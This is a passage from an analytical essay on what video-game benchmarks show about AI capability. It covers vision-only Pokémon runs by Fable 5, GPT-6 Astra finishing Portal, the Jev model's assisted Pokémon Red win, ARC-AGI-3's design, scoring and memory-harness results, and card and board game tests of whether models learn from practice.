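Anthropic did not publish the harness, define "minimal", or report the cost or the number of steps and attempts. One win in one attempt would be much stronger evidence than one win in twenty. The harness must also have had some form of memory, and the design of that memory could matter a good deal. On the same page, Anthropic reports that a file for notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8 in the card game *Slay the Spire*. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post promoting a rival harness, Strands Agents also asks how much Anthropic's harness contributed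 to the win.

A harness labelled "vision-only" may still give the model other information. Qingze Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, examined nine open-source harnesses for *Pokémon* and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some described as showing only the screen also put coordinates from the game's memory into the prompt. In another, the picture never reached the model.

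### A replication up to the first badge

Hu, the blogger who had followed Anthropic's changes to the stream's harness, then wrote a new harness of about 800 lines. Hu guessed at Anthropic's version from the company's older published code and its statements about harness design. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the conversation. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*, made one attempt and stopped it after 2,000 turns.

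Fable 5 caught its first wild Pokémon by turn 313, reached the second town with a gym at turn 1,381 and won the first badge at turn 1,785, by which point the run had cost $65.40. When the run ended, it had cost $73.50 and the model was on the road to Mt. Moon. It handled shops, battles and menus in Chinese. So Anthropic's central claim, that the model can play from pictures without being told where it is, holds for the opening of the game.

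Hu claims to have chosen the harder option wherever Anthropic gave no details, for instance by letting the game run while the model was thinking. But according to the prompt, the game advances only when Fable 5 acts, and the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes in a session of six and three-quarter hours. The game seems to have stood still for most of that time. This makes little difference in *Pokémon*, which mostly waits for the player anyway, but it weakens the argument that Hu's conditions were stricter than Anthropic's.

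Hu's prompt told Fable 5 to treat its notes as guesses and test them again. Hu added this rule because a small model had once written in its notes that it could not move in any direction, and had relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns while the screen showed otherwise. The same problem had occurred in the blackout episode on Claude's stream, so the rule may have helped Fable 5 considerably, even though it reveals nothing about the game.

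Hu concludes that finishing *FireRed* now depends on budget rather than capability, but the budget needed is very uncertain. In a later post, *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu estimates that the 2,000 turns covered about a tenth of the main story, so the whole game would take about 20,000 turns and cost $735. But Hu also estimates that a full game takes about 25 hours of play. At 19 minutes per 2,000 turns, that would be about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Both calculations assume a steady pace, but Opus 4.6 went through most of *Pokémon Red* quickly and then spent months in Victory Road. Performance up to the first badge is therefore a poor guide to performance on the late puzzles. So far, only Anthropic has provided evidence that Fable 5 can solve those puzzles.

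### Knowledge that was not on the screen

Hu read all of the model's reasoning while preparing the logs for publication. At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it. It added that it should then go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. Fable 5 did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Much later, it recognised an ordinary opponent as the boy who opens with a remark about shorts, and tried to recall which Pokémon he has. It also used the English names of towns and characters, although the screen showed Chinese ones.

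The parcel is the strongest of these examples because Fable 5 named it 141 turns before receiving it. The English names show only that the model recognised the places. The parcel's name must have come from training, even if the written reasoning is a poor guide to how the model decided what to do.

The prompt had instructed Fable 5, in capitals, not to rely on its memory of *Pokémon* games. Hu argues that no instruction can switch off such knowledge, since even recognising a health bar depends on having learned what one looks like. Fable 5 did follow the instruction in one sense, by treating its memories as predictions and waiting for the screen to confirm them. For example, it predicted that the rival would pick Charmander, and the screen then showed that he had.

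None of this shows how much the knowledge helped. Fable 5 spent more than half the run, from turn 313 to turn 1,381, getting from the first road to the second gym town, mostly through Viridian Forest, a small maze with maps widely available online. It spent some of those turns fighting and catching Pokémon, but a model that knew the map exactly should have got through far sooner. It also wrote down that ledges can be crossed only downwards, a rule it must have read many times, only after bumping into one on the first road. It seems to have known the story in detail but the terrain much less well, like the Claude models that played *Pokémon Red* before it.

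Hu compares the run to a closed-book exam taken by a student who has memorised the textbook. The comparison fits the model's knowledge of the plot, but it understates what the model did at each step. Even knowing that the parcel was in the shop, the model still had to find the shop, walk round the fence and notice that a menu was open.

### Portal with the game paused

*Portal*, released in 2007, is a three-dimensional puzzle game. The player uses a device to open two linked doorways on certain surfaces, then steps through them to cross gaps or falls into one to fly out of the other at speed. A developer who goes by CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the game on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI began releasing the model. The model reached the credits after 23 hours and 43 minutes.

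Rocky (2026), in *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own*, uses CozyBlaze's public notes to describe the harness. At the start of each round, Astra received a screenshot, the character's coordinates and the camera angle. It then wrote a plan of timed actions, specifying details such as how far to turn, how long to hold a key and when to fire. The game ran only while the harness carried out the plan, usually for a few seconds. CozyBlaze gave the model no hints or walkthrough and switched off web search. The run broke off once because of a capacity problem at OpenAI and continued in a faster mode.

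According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the model made 3,336 tool calls. These would have cost $571.18 at list price, but CozyBlaze's $200 monthly subscription covered them. With the pauses cut, the video lasts about two hours, so most of the 24 hours was thinking time. Astra processed about 435 million tokens, or some 130,000 per call. About 98 per cent of the tokens were cached input, text the system had already processed on earlier calls, so the model was working with a long history of the run.

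The pauses let Astra spend minutes on a jump that a person has to time by eye. The coordinates gave the character's exact position and showed whether a move had gone as planned, which is hard to judge from a picture only 360 pixels high. But Astra still had to find the walls, buttons and ledges in the picture. It also could not correct a plan that was already running, so it had to predict where the character would land.

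Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* calls the setting an unfamiliar 3D environment. Stegmüller, in *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt*, objects that *Portal* is so thoroughly documented that nobody can rule out that training helped. Switching off web search does not answer this objection, because the guides were online long before the model was trained, so it may have learned the solutions to every puzzle.

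The objection applies more to the puzzles than to the controls. A guide may tell the player to put one doorway high on the far wall and jump into the other, but not how many degrees to turn from a particular spot or how long to hold the forward key in CozyBlaze's format. Astra had to work these out, so the run is good evidence that it can act in a three-dimensional space when time is unlimited, but weak evidence that it could have solved the puzzles without having read about them. Its play in ARC-AGI-3, where no guide explains the rules, is more direct evidence on that question. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it keeping unusually precise notes on how the objects in those games interact. CozyBlaze does not regard the *Portal* run as a benchmark.

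### Jev and its list of options

TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, opened early access to it on 15 September 2026. Software sends Jev some data and a question, and Jev picks one of several named options or gives a score (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026). In TypeSafe's example, a customer-service program uses Jev to check whether a message requests a refund. Jev cannot write plans or process images.

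Within about ten days of the launch, several developers had Jev playing *Pokémon Red*. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes two of these projects. Christian Mathiesen first let Jev choose the buttons itself, and it never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. His later harness read the game's memory, listed the legal options and had Jev pick one. Andrew Boyd's harness also gave Jev a list of options, with facts about each. His run finished the game on 23 September, after less than a week.

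Picking a destination from a list is much easier than pressing the buttons to reach it. Suppose a door is 20 tiles away and only one sequence of 20 presses leads there. A player who presses the four direction keys at random has one chance in 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, of walking straight to it. If the harness offers the door as one of four destinations and does the walking, a random choice succeeds one time in four, and the model only has to know that the door is the right place to go.

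Boyd's harness also changed throughout the run. Claude Opus 5 read the game log, looked for places where Jev was stuck, and altered the options or their wording. The list of changes has 474 entries, most of which pair a failure with a correction. Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. Opus 5 also cut the text sent to Jev by about two thirds and replaced numbers with words. Viewers sent in tips, and the useful ones were added to the options.

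This was a much larger intervention than Zhang's additions during Gemini's first run. Opus 5 was very likely trained on the same guides as Fable 5, so knowledge of the game could reach Jev through the choice and wording of the options, even if Jev had none of its own. Much of the credit for the win therefore belongs to Opus 5, Boyd and the viewers. To find out how much Jev contributed, one could test how far a program gets by picking at random from the same final list of options.

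| Run | What the model received | What it chose | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in *FireRed*, Hu's run | Screenshot and its own notes | Buttons | First badge, in 1,785 turns |
| GPT-6 Astra in *Portal* | Screenshot, position and camera angle | Timed sequences of actions | Finished |
| Jev in *Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen's first version | Data, no picture | Buttons | First town |
| Jev in *Pokémon Red*, Boyd's run | Options with facts, revised by Opus 5 | One option | Finished |

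The last column shows a better result for Jev in Boyd's run than for Fable 5 in Hu's, but Jev could not leave the first town when its task was closest to Fable 5's. Different developers built the Jev versions, so their results are not a controlled comparison, but small differences in programming are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A finished game therefore means little unless we know which decisions the model made.

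### Separating what a model knows from what it can do

Removing supports from the harness shows what the model can do without them, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of the game. Measuring that knowledge requires changing the game or the model.

Hu first tried Fable 5 on another official game, *Pokémon Crystal*. In 763 turns and three fresh starts, the model never got across Route 29, the first road out of the starting town, although it understood the ledges and kept careful notes of what it had tried. Hu took this as a sign that the model played well only where its memory was detailed. But *Crystal* is also an old and well-documented game, its graphics are coarser than *FireRed*'s, and a single awkward ledge can hold up a player for a long time.

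In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports that the model won the first badge in *Pokémon Sapphire* after about 1,110 turns, nearly 700 fewer than in *FireRed*. It again wrote down events before they happened, including a fight in a wood it had not yet entered. It also misidentified the game throughout as *Pokémon Ruby*, the companion game with an almost identical story. Hu attributes the faster progress to two changes in the harness, which no longer prescribed what to write in the notes or advised short button sequences. Because the game had also changed, it is unclear from this run how much either change helped.

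In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu gave the same task to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 knew the outline of the story but little about the maps, and after 1,999 actions it was still in Viridian Forest. At one point it rewrote its notes and left out that it had already delivered the parcel. It walked all the way back to the start to deliver it again, until it realised from its team that the note was wrong. Hu suggests that map knowledge accounts for much of the difference between Kimi K3 and Fable 5. That is possible, but Fable 5 may also be the better player, and a trial with one game cannot separate the two explanations.

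The most useful of these trials used a game with hardly any guides, *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket*, a fan-made release from January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. Hu used a Chinese translation, again gave Fable 5 a limit of 2,000 turns, and compared the results with those from *FireRed*.

| Over 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play (Hu's estimate) | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1 |
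| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of a repeated conversation | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress. It wrote "blocked" more than three times as often, but it also wrote far more text, so the rate per token nearly doubled. It learned from experience. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained and won. It also worked out for itself which colour of water it could cross.

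In its most revealing mistake, Fable 5 could not find its way back to a Pokémon Center it had already seen. It stood in front of the building at turn 456, described it correctly and walked on. More than 1,100 turns later, a character sent it to someone there. Hu blames the difficulty of turning pixels into a mental map, and thinks text may be a poor medium for maps. But Fable 5 had recognised the building, so this failure began with what it chose to record, and a one-line note at turn 456 might have prevented it.

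The result fits the view that guides had made *FireRed* much easier, but *Team Rocket* may also be a harder game. Hu acknowledges this and describes its opening maze as much harder than anything in Pallet Town. Fable 5 also had some relevant knowledge. *Team Rocket*'s menus and battles work much like those of the official games, and the player's base is a warehouse from *FireRed* whose locked doors the model recalled. The model therefore lacked most knowledge of the plot and maps but still had general knowledge of *Pokémon*. Hu's conclusion that no special training carries over to an unseen game is too strong, since the model still fought, shopped and kept notes competently.

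Hu next plans to rearrange the map of *FireRed*, so that the pictures and rules stay the same but the directions the model remembers are wrong. As of 9 September, Hu's list of posts did not include a result. The test would resemble the counterfactual tasks of 2023, which kept addition but changed the base. If performance dropped, it could be because the model had lost the help of correct memories, because false ones had misled it, or both.

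A third version of the game could separate these effects. It would have the new map together with new names and pictures, so that the model does not recognise *FireRed* and has no particular expectations. If *T* is the average number of turns needed to reach the same milestone, then

help from correct memories = *T*(disguised) − *T*(original)

harm from false memories = *T*(rearranged) − *T*(disguised)

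If the original takes 1,800 turns, the disguised version 3,000 and the rearranged one 3,600, correct memories save 1,200 turns and false ones add 600. Comparing only the original with the rearranged version would give 1,800 and overstate the value of the guides by half. The calculation is valid only if the new map is as hard as the old one and the new pictures are as easy to read, which people who have never played the game could check.

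Randomised games would make such tests easier to repeat. A program can move items, change opponents or reconnect doors differently for every run, so publishing one version doesn't reveal the next. The program must also check that each version can be finished, or the test could include impossible games, like the impossible River Crossing puzzles. If it moved only the items, a model could still use the map it remembers, so it has to change everything the model isn't meant to know in advance.

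New commercial releases need no such alterations, but they stay unfamiliar only until players publish guides and a later model trains on them. They also borrow many conventions from older games, such as keys that open doors and shops that sell potions. They have no familiar version for comparison, so the best available standard is how quickly people learn the same game.

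## 2025 to 2026: games the models had not seen

ARC Prize has built a set of games that are new to everyone who plays them, and it scores models against people who are also playing for the first time. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but its first official score on the new games was 7.8 per cent.

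### From puzzles to games

The first two ARC-AGI tests are sets of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games, gives the early results for both tests. In 2020 the best program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and by 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first test and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

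The foundation believes training had made the puzzles familiar by then, even though the test puzzles were secret. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, let it solve them, check the answers with a program and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle is just another example of a task the model knows. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which translated the numbers in a puzzle into the test's colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The model had clearly seen such puzzles before, though this doesn't show how much they contributed to its score.

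### No instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing explains what the controls do or how to win. The game changes only when the player acts. In a game code-named cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture, but must find this out by trying the keys.

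The designers tried to keep out anything a player could know from elsewhere, except basic knowledge that people share, such as that objects persist and that things fall. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The team also checked whether one program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably had too much in common.

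Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction that a player can sometimes pass by luck, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far with something new. The designers ran up to a million random moves on the later levels to check that chance alone would not solve them.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private, which means the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk that they leak. The last 55 are for its competition, and very few people have access to them. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

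The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. It tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. For many games, six or more did. Each game has therefore been solved by someone without special training, but a typical person would not finish them all.

### Counting actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If *a* is the model's number of actions on a level and *h* is the human baseline, the paper's formula for the level is

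*S* = min(1, *h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 40 actions, a model that takes 60 scores (40/60)², or 44 per cent, and one that takes 80 scores 25 per cent. Squaring the ratio penalises blind trial and error more heavily. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, so any level it finishes scores at least 4 per cent.

Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, level *l* has weight *l*, and the game's score is

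*E* = (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

With six levels, the weights add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 per cent. If it needed twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 7 per cent. The final result is the average over all games.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, but ARC Prize now uses the median of the players who completed it. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for these games, a model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115 per cent for a level, but the extra credit can't make up for unfinished levels.

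Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, which is one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It does not measure computation or what the player knew beforehand, though the designers tried to control for prior knowledge by making the games unusual.

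### From under 1 per cent to the maximum

No leading model reached 1 per cent at the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 0.37 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, a model would score about 0.35 per cent by solving the first level of four games at human speed and nothing else.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts at the public games to find out why the models failed. Most often, the models noticed what a key did but could not work out from this how to win. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never used the two together to copy the target.

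The models also mistook the new games for old ones, including *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Breakout*, even when only part of the picture looked similar. They wasted actions on moves that would make sense in the old games. In these cases the training data made the models play worse, much as knowledge of the tea in a later *Pokémon* remake had misled Gemini.

Passing a level could also mislead the models. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was too easy to expose the mistake. On the second level, which required pushing objects of the right shape into place, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

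Scores then rose quickly. Alberto observed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that they would reach the test's maximum by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they reached it sooner.

| Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at the launch | Standard | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
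| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

### What each harness keeps

The last two rows describe the same model in the same month. The difference lies in what the model can remember between turns.

The Standard harness is the same for every company. The model sees the notes it has chosen to carry forward, but its private reasoning disappears after each action. If it works out on turn 30 that a wall blocks only red objects and doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on turn 31. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory functions that the model's developer offers. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

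OpenAI had argued for this in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with these two functions switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 per cent, against the official 7.8. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title describes a threefold one, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. With its memory intact, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82, one of the games in OpenAI's demonstration.

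Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are acceptable, but a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format is not. He granted that allowing these settings could make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

Astra's score depended mainly on memory. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent and, oddly, did better with reasoning switched off (35.2) than at the lowest setting (17.5). This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness can keep.

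Better memory also lowered the cost, from $26,098 for the 62.7 per cent run to $18,817, or about $340 a game, for the 99.9 per cent run. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it treats them alike. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare a model with people, since people also keep their train of thought between key presses. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mixes scores from the two. It lists Astra at 99.9 per cent, Opus 5 at 30.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8, and only a footnote mentions the different settings. On the same harness as the other two models, Astra scored 62.7, about twice Opus 5's score.

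### How Astra played

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that the best models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

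Its notes were short and close to algebra. They listed where to click for each operation and gave plans as ordered changes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each pair is the colour of a moving part. Such notes are easier to check and reuse than descriptions in sentences. Claude's notes in *Pokémon*, by contrast, had often recorded guesses in words that later made them look like facts.

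In another trial, with the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would go, and finally one to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

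Despite the near-perfect score, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a maximum score would not prove this. The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that someone designed. Much of what people learn to do outside games has none of these properties. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and a system's ability to improve itself.

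### Could training have made the games familiar?

The developers of these models had a reason and the means to train on similar games. The 25 public games show the format, and a program can judge whether a player has won, so the method that probably made the earlier puzzles familiar could work here too. The foundation tries to discount gains from direct preparation, but it can only discount those it knows about. OpenAI states that the two settings it used for Astra were not aimed at ARC-AGI-3, but this statement covers only the harness, not the training data.

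The hidden games offer some protection against memorisation. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at zero on another game. Help tuned to a few games did not carry over, and a model that had only learned the public games should have the same difficulty with the hidden ones. A score of 99.9 per cent on the hidden games therefore rules out simple memorisation, unless those games leaked.

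The score on the hidden games does not rule out training on a wide variety of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, and cites five games that no model had solved before. Those five games were public, so they are weaker evidence on this point than the hidden-game score.

Even after such training, the result could show real generalisation to new games of the same type. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a model that had practised on enough tasks learned a method for the whole family, including tasks it had never seen. Practice on thousands of grid games could likewise teach a model to test each control, watch what changes and write down the rule. Success at new grid games would be much weaker evidence of how well the model handles other kinds of task. An ARC-AGI-3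 score alone cannot show whether the model's ability extends beyond such games.

The format of the games may also have kept models from showing abilities they already had. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of text games whose rules the player must discover, includes a side experiment with five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of characters instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. A preview version of the same model had scored 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 itself. Five games are a small sample, and removing the grids may also have made the puzzles easier. But the result suggests that much of the early failure came from difficulty reading the grids, and that some of the later improvement came from reading them better.

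*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reading the picture can't have been the obstacle, because models could solve some of the games through the same interface once they had a suitable harness. But the Duke harness let the model run code on its record of past screens, and that code may have done much of the reading. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Terra also misread the symbols in one game until it wrote a program to examine the pixels.

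### Arcade games with the rules supplied

Researchers can also describe unfamiliar games in a simple formal language, and a program turns each description into a playable game. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used such a language to test models on 118 arcade-style games. Togelius, who had called for tests on unfamiliar games, is a co-author. New games and levels are quick to write, so researchers can replace those that models have trained on.

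At every step, the model received the rules in plain English, a map made of text characters, a key to the characters, and the player's position, and then chose one move. It had no record of earlier moves. The researchers tried adding a history of up to 20,000 tokens, but this raised the cost without clearly improving play.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, won about 10 per cent of its attempts across the whole collection and failed 477 of the 540 levels. The team then compared six models on six games with five levels each. The table gives win rates for two of the models and for OLETS, an ordinary search program that can try out moves in a simulation before choosing one.

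| Game | GPT-4o mini (%) | o3-mini (%) | OLETS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aliens* | 8 | 80 | 100 |
| *Boulderdash* | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| *Escape* | 4 | 44 | 68 |
| *Realsokoban* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Sokoban* | 0 | 52 | 24 |
| *Zelda* | 0 | 72 | 76 |

On average, o3-mini, an early reasoning model, won 41 per cent of its games and GPT-4o mini won 2 per cent. The search program won 54 per cent, but o3-mini did better at pushing boxes in *Sokoban*. The models typically made spatial mistakes, such as confusing rows with columns, judging distant objects to be adjacent, or repeatedly walking into a wall with a key on the other side. One Gemini model lost track of its character after picking up a key because the character's symbol on the map had changed, even though the prompt explained the new symbol.

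The method could produce less familiar games than these. Several are versions of classics, and the prompt included advice on strategy. Because the models were also given the rules, their failures are evidence of poor planning on a map, but weak evidence about whether they could discover rules. The models are also one to two years old. The language would be more useful now for producing games that nobody has played, with the rules left out of the prompt.

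### A new card game with some old parts

Commercial sequels can serve as natural experiments because they mix familiar material with new. *Slay the Spire 2*, released in March 2026, is a card game in which the player fights a series of enemies, adds cards to a deck after each win and starts again after dying. Some of its characters come from the first game, which players had discussed online for years, and others are new.

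*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes how one experienced player spent $100 to have Claude play the game. The harness sent Claude the full state of the game as text, including the description of every card and effect, so Claude didn't need to read the screen. Claude could keep one file of notes for the current attempt and another that lasted across attempts.

It first played the Necrobinder, a new character, in four games split between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and never beat the first main boss. The Necrobinder has a skeleton companion, Osty, who absorbs damage. One starting card also does extra damage equal to Osty's health, so strengthening Osty helps both defence and attack. The text included this explanation on every turn, but neither model built its play around it.

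Opus 4.6 then played the Ironclad, a character from the first game, and got well into the second act. There it met a new boss, a sandworm, which started a countdown from 4. The description hinted that something would happen at zero, and the model had cards that could delay the countdown. It chose to let the countdown run out to see what would happen, and died.

The contrast between the two characters fits the view that Claude depended on familiar material. Claude played both in the same game with the same harness, a control that few other comparisons have. But it played only a handful of games, and the author admits that the Ironclad is simpler to play. A fair test would need many games with each character and some measure of how much harder the Necrobinder is for people new to both.

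Claude also misapplied familiar advice. It kept refusing new cards because it wanted a small deck, which is sensible late in the game but usually fatal at the start, when the first cards are weak. Opus took more useful notes than Sonnet. It recorded enemies' attack patterns, which would be useful again, while Sonnet noted that playing a particular card on turn 3 had been perfect. Neither wrote down what it did not understand or planned a way to find out. At one point Claude expected a delayed effect to kill an enemy before it attacked, though the effect works only after the attack. It sometimes got this timing right and sometimes wrong, but it never made a note to watch what happened the next time.

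### Practice without improvement

A person who plays a difficult game 30 times usually gets better at it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models do too. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure game played mostly with cards. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They could take notes, and Epoch told them to aim for the best possible score in the last fifth of their playthroughs.

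Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all three stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21 objectives. Epoch guesses that a newcomer would complete between zero and eight objectives the first time, and thinks the models start out better than many newcomers. Recent models beat those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

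Much of the difficulty came from one rule. When an enemy or obstacle tires the player, cards leave the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. If *f* is the average number of cards lost this way per round, Epoch's figures fit

rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + *f*)

which is what one would expect if a 24-card deck also loses one card per round in normal play. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than 8, so they had about half as much time as the expert to complete their objectives. They tended to chase an objective before dealing with the creatures that were tiring them, and they kept doing so in later playthroughs.

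The models also wasted much of their practice by choosing from a narrow range of decks. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter or a fifth as many kinds of deck as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

Some of these failures are understandable. Even by Epoch's coarse count, there are 32 types of deck, and the models had only 24 practice games. The cards also come in random order, so one bad result is weak evidence about a deck. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, testing a key once can be enough to establish what it does. But the models also failed to learn to avoid fatigue, which a player can learn in a few dozen rounds with any deck.

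Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player. With the guide, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in a series of ten playthroughs without it. Epoch first called this gain modest, and later reported a larger one from a guide with more specific steps. The models could therefore play better with the right instructions, but did not work out such instructions from their own experience.

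Epoch concludes that the models remain fairly limited by their training distributions. The result supports this, but the human standard is one expert who had already mastered the game, and nobody has yet published how fast beginners improve over the same 30 playthroughs. The models might also do better with a different harness, although a few informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference.

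### Newer models and their notes

EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 mostly tested different generations of models, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict on whether models can learn from experience. The models that failed to improve on EBR-bench also scored below 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch published its EBR-bench results on 1 July 2026, before Opus 5 and Astra were released.

The tests also require different kinds of learning. An ARC-AGI-3 game is short enough that a model with the right harness can retain much of what it has worked out until the end. Thirty playthroughs of a board game are too long for that, so the model has to decide which lessons to keep and then apply them after what would be weeks of play for a human. Astra fell from 99.9 to 62.7 per cent when it had only its own notes to rely on, which suggests that this was still a weakness in September.

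Anthropic has reported progress on this point. In June it claimed that a file of notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8 in the first *Slay the Spire*, and that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. The announcement gives only these ratios, so they don't show how large the gains were. Gains of 10 points for Opus 4.8 and 30 for Fable 5 would be impressive, but gains of 1 and 3 would be unimportant. The first *Slay the Spire* is also well documented, so some of the useful notes may have repeated what the model had already read.

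The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8, which gained less from notes in Anthropic's comparison, was one of the models that did not improve in Epoch's test. Running Fable 5 or Astra on EBR-bench, with and without notes, would show whether the newer models can learn from practice at a game they know little about. Testing human beginners over the same number of playthroughs would also help, because a model's failure to improve is weaker evidence that it can't learn if people need 50 games to improve than if they need five.

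## What the games show about general intelligence

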